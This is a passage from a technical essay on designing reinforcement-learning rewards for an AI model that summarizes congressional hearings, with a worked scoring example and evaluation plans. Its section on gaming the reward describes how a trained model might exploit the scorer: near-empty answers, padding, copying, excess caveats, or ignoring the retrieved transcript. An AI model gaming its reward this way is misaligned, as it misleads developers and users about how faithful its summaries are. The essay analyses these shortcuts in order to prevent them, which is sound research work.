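1. Collect full transcripts. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, provide 16,130 House and Senate hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress, divided into 3.3 million stretches of speech with questions and answers labeled. MeetingBank adds city councils.
2. Pair each transcript with clips, captions and press releases made from it. *C-QUERI* has none of these, so the developer must gather them from both parties' websites and social media accounts.
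3. Build a search tool that returns pages as they stood on a chosen date. A search set on the evening of a hearing should find the video and captions but no official transcript. In some exercises, remove the record entirely, so that the best possible answer has to say what is missing.
4. Prepare an answer key from the full transcript, with its claims, their speakers, and the important points from each party's turns. Reviewers from both parties should agree on the list of points.
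5. Fine-tune the model on checked summaries. Then give it only the partisan material and the search tool, have it write eight answers to each request, and reward the better ones.

The labels in *C-QUERI* need some correction before a model is trained on them. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 stretches of speech by hand and found that 94 percent had the right boundaries. But in the most recent Congress, 77 of 500 were wrong, and in 69 of those the software had merged separate stretches into one. Training on these errors would penalize a model for naming the right speaker. The labels for questions and answers were 87 percent accurate, and most of the errors involved questions, so an accusation made in a question could be mislabeled as testimony.

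The reward could be this weighted sum:

R = 0.15F + 0.30S + 0.20A + 0.20C + 0.15G

- F is 1 if the model found and used the fullest record available, and 0 otherwise.
- S is the share of the answer's claims that the record supports, whoever made them.
- A is the share of attributed statements that name the right speaker.
- C is the share of each party's important points that the answer includes, using the lower of the two parties' shares.
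- G starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for each important gap left unstated and for each gap statement that is false or irrelevant, down to 0.

Suppose the user supplies Rep. Hale's clip from the crop insurance hearing, and the search tool can find a caption transcript. The answer key lists three points from the majority's turns: the agency paid claims on unplanted land, it did so in error, and it recovered most of the money. It lists two from the minority's: a third of inspector jobs were vacant, and the agency promised a report. One answer relies on the clip:

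> Rep. Hale asked whether the agency had paid claims on unplanted land, and its administrator, Dana Ortiz, said yes. She gave no explanation. No transcript of this hearing exists.

Another uses the transcript:

> The hearing was mostly about late payments to farmers. Rep. Hale asked whether the agency had paid claims on unplanted land. Its administrator, Dana Ortiz, said it had paid them in error and had recovered most of the money. Rep. Lund said a third of inspector jobs were vacant. I used automatic captions and haven't checked them against the video.

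| Term | Weight | Clip answer | Transcript answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, record found | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| S, claims supported | 0.30 | 3/4 | 7/7 |
| A, speakers right | 0.20 | 2/2 | 4/5 |
| C, coverage of each side | 0.20 | 0 | 1/2 |
| G, gap statements | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.425 | 0.86 |

The clip answer fails on coverage because it includes nothing from the minority. It also falsely states that no transcript exists and doesn't disclose that it relied on one clip. The transcript answer leaves out the promised report and attributes one of Ortiz's statements to Lund. The penalty for that misattribution is only 0.04, which seems too small for a false claim about what a politician said. A developer could raise the weight on A or fail any answer that misattributes an important statement.

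### How a model could game the reward

Training reinforces a trick as strongly as an honest summary if both score the same, and one obvious trick is to say very little. Suppose the model opens the transcript and then writes only "A House subcommittee held a hearing on crop insurance." If A counts as 1 when there is nothing to attribute, this answer scores 0.80, losing points only for coverage. That is above the 0.695 average of all three answers, so GRPO would make this useless sentence more likely.

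Adding the terms together lets a good score on one make up for a zero on another. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this by combining precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2SC/(S + C) in the notation used here. Replacing the separate terms for S and C with 0.5 times this score lowers the one-sentence answer to 0.50 and gives the transcript answer 0.79. They also tried setting the reward to zero for any note with an F1 score below 0.6, and training then needed two passes through the data instead of three. But a cutoff like this could stall a weaker model, because if every answer scores zero, none is above average.

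Rewarding detail creates the opposite problem. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They compared several rewards:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
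| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row looks best on accuracy and detail alone, but a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers only 37 percent of the time. A model could pad a hearing summary in the same way, with members' home states and the committee's history. Adding a relevance term, or counting only the points in the answer key toward coverage, would remove the benefit of padding.

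A model can also score well easily by copying long passages, since the transcript supports its own words. Copying is worse when the source is a hearing, because a copied speech carries the speaker's slant. A word limit helps, as does a penalty for long runs of copied words that exempts short quotations if they are marked and attributed.

A model could also pad its answer with caveats because some of them might be needed. The G term discourages this by penalizing irrelevant ones. The developer can check the caveats fairly reliably in training because it chose which records to hide. The model would still need some exercises where the full record is available and a caveat adds nothing to the score.

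A model could also game the F term by opening the transcript and then writing from the clip anyway. Requiring a timestamp for each important claim would make this harder. A model could easily raise its coverage by writing "Rep. Lund also spoke", so the scorer should look for Lund's points and ignore bare mentions of the name. The speaker-by-speaker reconstruction by Cunningham and colleagues could do this, but it would need an extra model call for each speaker.

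A model can learn to satisfy the checker without summarizing more faithfully, and this is the hardest shortcut to rule out. In the 2023 experiment, the checker accepted 95 percent of the trained model's summaries, while human raters fully approved 57 percent. But the gap was almost as wide before training, and both scores rose by about 30 points, so most of that improvement was probably real. Chen and colleagues trained with one version of their checker and evaluated with another, which is a sensible precaution, but the two versions work the same way and nobody checked the answers by hand. Requiring several different checkers to agree, as Ye and colleagues do, makes it harder for a model to exploit the weaknesses of any one checker.

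### Testing the trained model

The final test should use hearings held after the model's training data ends. The transcripts in *C-QUERI* were all available by April 2022, so a current model was probably trained on news about many of those hearings and could answer from memory without finding the record. Official transcripts of newer hearings often won't be out yet, so testers would have to correct caption transcripts against the video.

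Testers should run the swapped-party test both before and after training to see whether the training introduced a bias. They must replace members' names as well as party labels, because names can reveal party. Rudra and colleagues trained a classifier that guessed a questioner's party with 92 percent accuracy when the text included names, but only 59 percent when it didn't. Always guessing the larger party would have been right about 52 percent of the time.

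Wording can be partisan even on a quiet subject. The classifier beat the baseline by about 11 points in the Veterans' Affairs committees but by only 2 in House Oversight, perhaps because both parties question witnesses aggressively there. General-purpose language models without special training for the task couldn't beat the baseline. Hidden clues to party are probably a small problem for this test once testers remove the names.

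People should also audit a random sample of summaries against the video. Each summary needs reviewers with different politics who don't know which model wrote it. They should answer narrow questions, such as whether Ortiz said what the summary claims and whether the summary leaves out anything that would change the meaning. The developer should publish the results separately for conservative and liberal reviewers, because an average could hide that one group found a summary fair and the other didn't.

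Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to check one long answer by hand. At that price, reviewing 1,000 summaries three times each would cost $12,000, though a summary of a three-hour hearing would surely take longer to check and so cost more. A large AI company could afford this as an occasional audit, but checking by hand is much too slow for scoring answers during training.

### What training can't fix

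Official transcripts are edited, so a model rewarded for matching them may learn to prefer the edited wording to what the speaker said. The transcripts are good enough for training a model to report who argued what, but the reference answers for exact quotations should come from the video.

The people who write the answer key have political views too, and these can affect whether they count something like the vacant inspector jobs as an important point. The model will learn their sense of importance from thousands of such decisions. Using reviewers from both parties helps with disputes between the parties, but less with subjects that both ignore. Recording the reviewers' disagreements and excluding the disputed points from the reward would at least keep the model from learning one side's answer.

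Skills a model learns from congressional proceedings may not carry over to other bodies. Members of Congress take turns and question witnesses under rules that most councils don't share, and Rudra and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other legislatures. The C term assumes two parties. In a chamber with ten, one silent party would bring the lowest share to zero, so the term would have to count only parties that spoke. At a council meeting, many speakers are residents with no party label.

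The medical results carried over to a second dataset, but both datasets consisted of conversations between doctors and patients. A developer who wants the model to summarize councils or foreign parliaments should also train and test it on records from those bodies. Some are available, including the Portuguese municipal minutes in *CitiLink-Summ* (2026), but minutes often leave out who argued what, so a model can't learn from them to name the right speaker.
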